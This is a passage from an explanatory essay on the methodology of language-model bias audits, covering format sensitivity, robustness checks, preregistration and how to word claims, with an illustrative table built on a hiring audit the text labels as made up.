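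Readers also can't assume that the checks on GPT-3.5 apply to the other four models. Hida and colleagues compared how the same ten formats affected different models' gender-bias scores on questions that didn't give enough information to answer. In some pairs of models, the formats that raised one model's score tended to raise the other's, with a rank correlation of up to 0.73, but in other pairs the correlation was as low as −0.64. The effect of format can also differ between topics, and Manvi and colleagues checked two of five sensitive topics. In Hida and colleagues' study, gender and racial bias scores rose and fell together across formats in Gemma 2 9B, with a correlation of 0.94, but in Gemma 2 2B the correlation was −0.52.

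The evidence for the direction of the bias is better. The correlation with infant survival stayed positive for both topics, after every change and with both readouts. The team's most persuasive check, which they didn't present as a robustness test, was to ask ChatGPT questions in ordinary language. These questions had no rating scale, coordinates or address, so several of the rival explanations don't apply. The countries ChatGPT listed for qualities such as kind or intelligent neighbours had a median of 3.15 infant deaths per 1,000 births, compared with 14 for those it left out. It also chose Africa over Europe for a different quality, in 7 of 10 requests about meeting diverse people.

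Later studies of newer models have tested rewordings, reversed scales and coordinates alone, and mostly found a correlation in the same direction. So the broad claim that language models rate poorer places lower has held up well. But the original four checks did little to establish it, and they don't show that the size of the correlation is stable.

A narrower claim would be accurate: "For GPT-3.5, removing the coordinates, the nearby places or the address left the correlations for likability and attractiveness positive, between 0.34 and 0.56. When the most probable rating was used, removing the address lowered them by 0.13 and 0.16."

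Supporting a stronger claim wouldn't have required a much larger experiment. The main experiment used 2,000 locations and 16 topics, or 32,000 prompts per model. Testing 59 random rewordings on 200 locations and the five sensitive topics would take 59,000. With so few locations, the auditor would need a fairly wide tolerance and would have to use the same locations for every wording.

### Fixing the checks in advance

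All of these calculations assume that the auditor reports every check. Suppose a finding is so fragile that it passes only half of all checks. If the auditor commits to four, the chance that all four pass is 1 in 16, or about 6 percent. If the auditor instead runs eight and reports only four that passed, readers see the same four passes, but the chance of at least four passing is 64 percent.

Choosing mild checks can make a finding look more robust than it is, even if nobody hides a result. Saltelli and colleagues describe how modellers may "massage" the ranges of their inputs until the output looks acceptable. In a bias audit, the equivalent would be testing only paraphrases that change a word or two. A critic can do the reverse and search for the one strange prompt that overturns a finding. Lior and colleagues note that when models' score ranges overlap, someone can pick a prompt that suggests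 a particular ranking.

The remedy is to write down the plan before seeing results, preferably in a public registry. The plan should specify the claim, the pool of prompts and how to draw from it, the number of checks, the tolerance, and how to count refusals and invalid answers. Recording the random seed lets others confirm that the auditor used the prompts that were randomly drawn. Using an established questionnaire, as Sharma and colleagues did, settles the wording and scoring before the audit begins, though the auditor must still decide which comparisons to make.

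A plan can let the auditor keep collecting data until the confidence interval is narrow enough, because that rule doesn't depend on the direction of the result. It shouldn't let the auditor continue until a check passes, since almost any check will pass eventually with enough attempts.

Registration can't turn an easy check into a hard one, and an auditor who followed the plan too strictly would miss problems nobody expected. Vohra and Ravikiran discovered their unbalanced name schedule only because they looked again after an unexpected result. Auditors should run extra checks when something seems odd, and label them as additions.

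### Wording the claim

These examples use the made-up hiring audit, which has a gap of 0.40 rating points and a tolerance of 0.15. The numbers in the right-hand column are also made up.

| Evidence | A claim it supports |
|---|---|
| One prompt, many cases and repeats | "With this prompt, the model rated White-sounding names 0.40 points higher." |
| Four chosen removals, one at a time | "The gap changed by less than 0.15 after each of four removals. The audit did not test them together." |
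| Six independent templates with the same sign | "All six templates favoured White-sounding names (p = 0.03)." |
| 20 randomly drawn templates | "Across templates of this kind, the average gap was 0.38, with a 95 percent interval from 0.30 to 0.46." |
| 59 randomly drawn paraphrases, all within tolerance | "With 95 percent confidence, the gap stays within 0.15 of the original for at least 95 percent of these paraphrases." |
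| All 16 combinations of four components | "The gap stayed within 0.15 of the original under every combination of these settings." |

Each claim should also state the model and version, the names used and the kind of job, and list any checks that failed. If one language model wrote all 59 paraphrases, a claim about "these paraphrases" covers only that model's wording, which may be more polite and grammatical than the prompts a busy recruiter would type.
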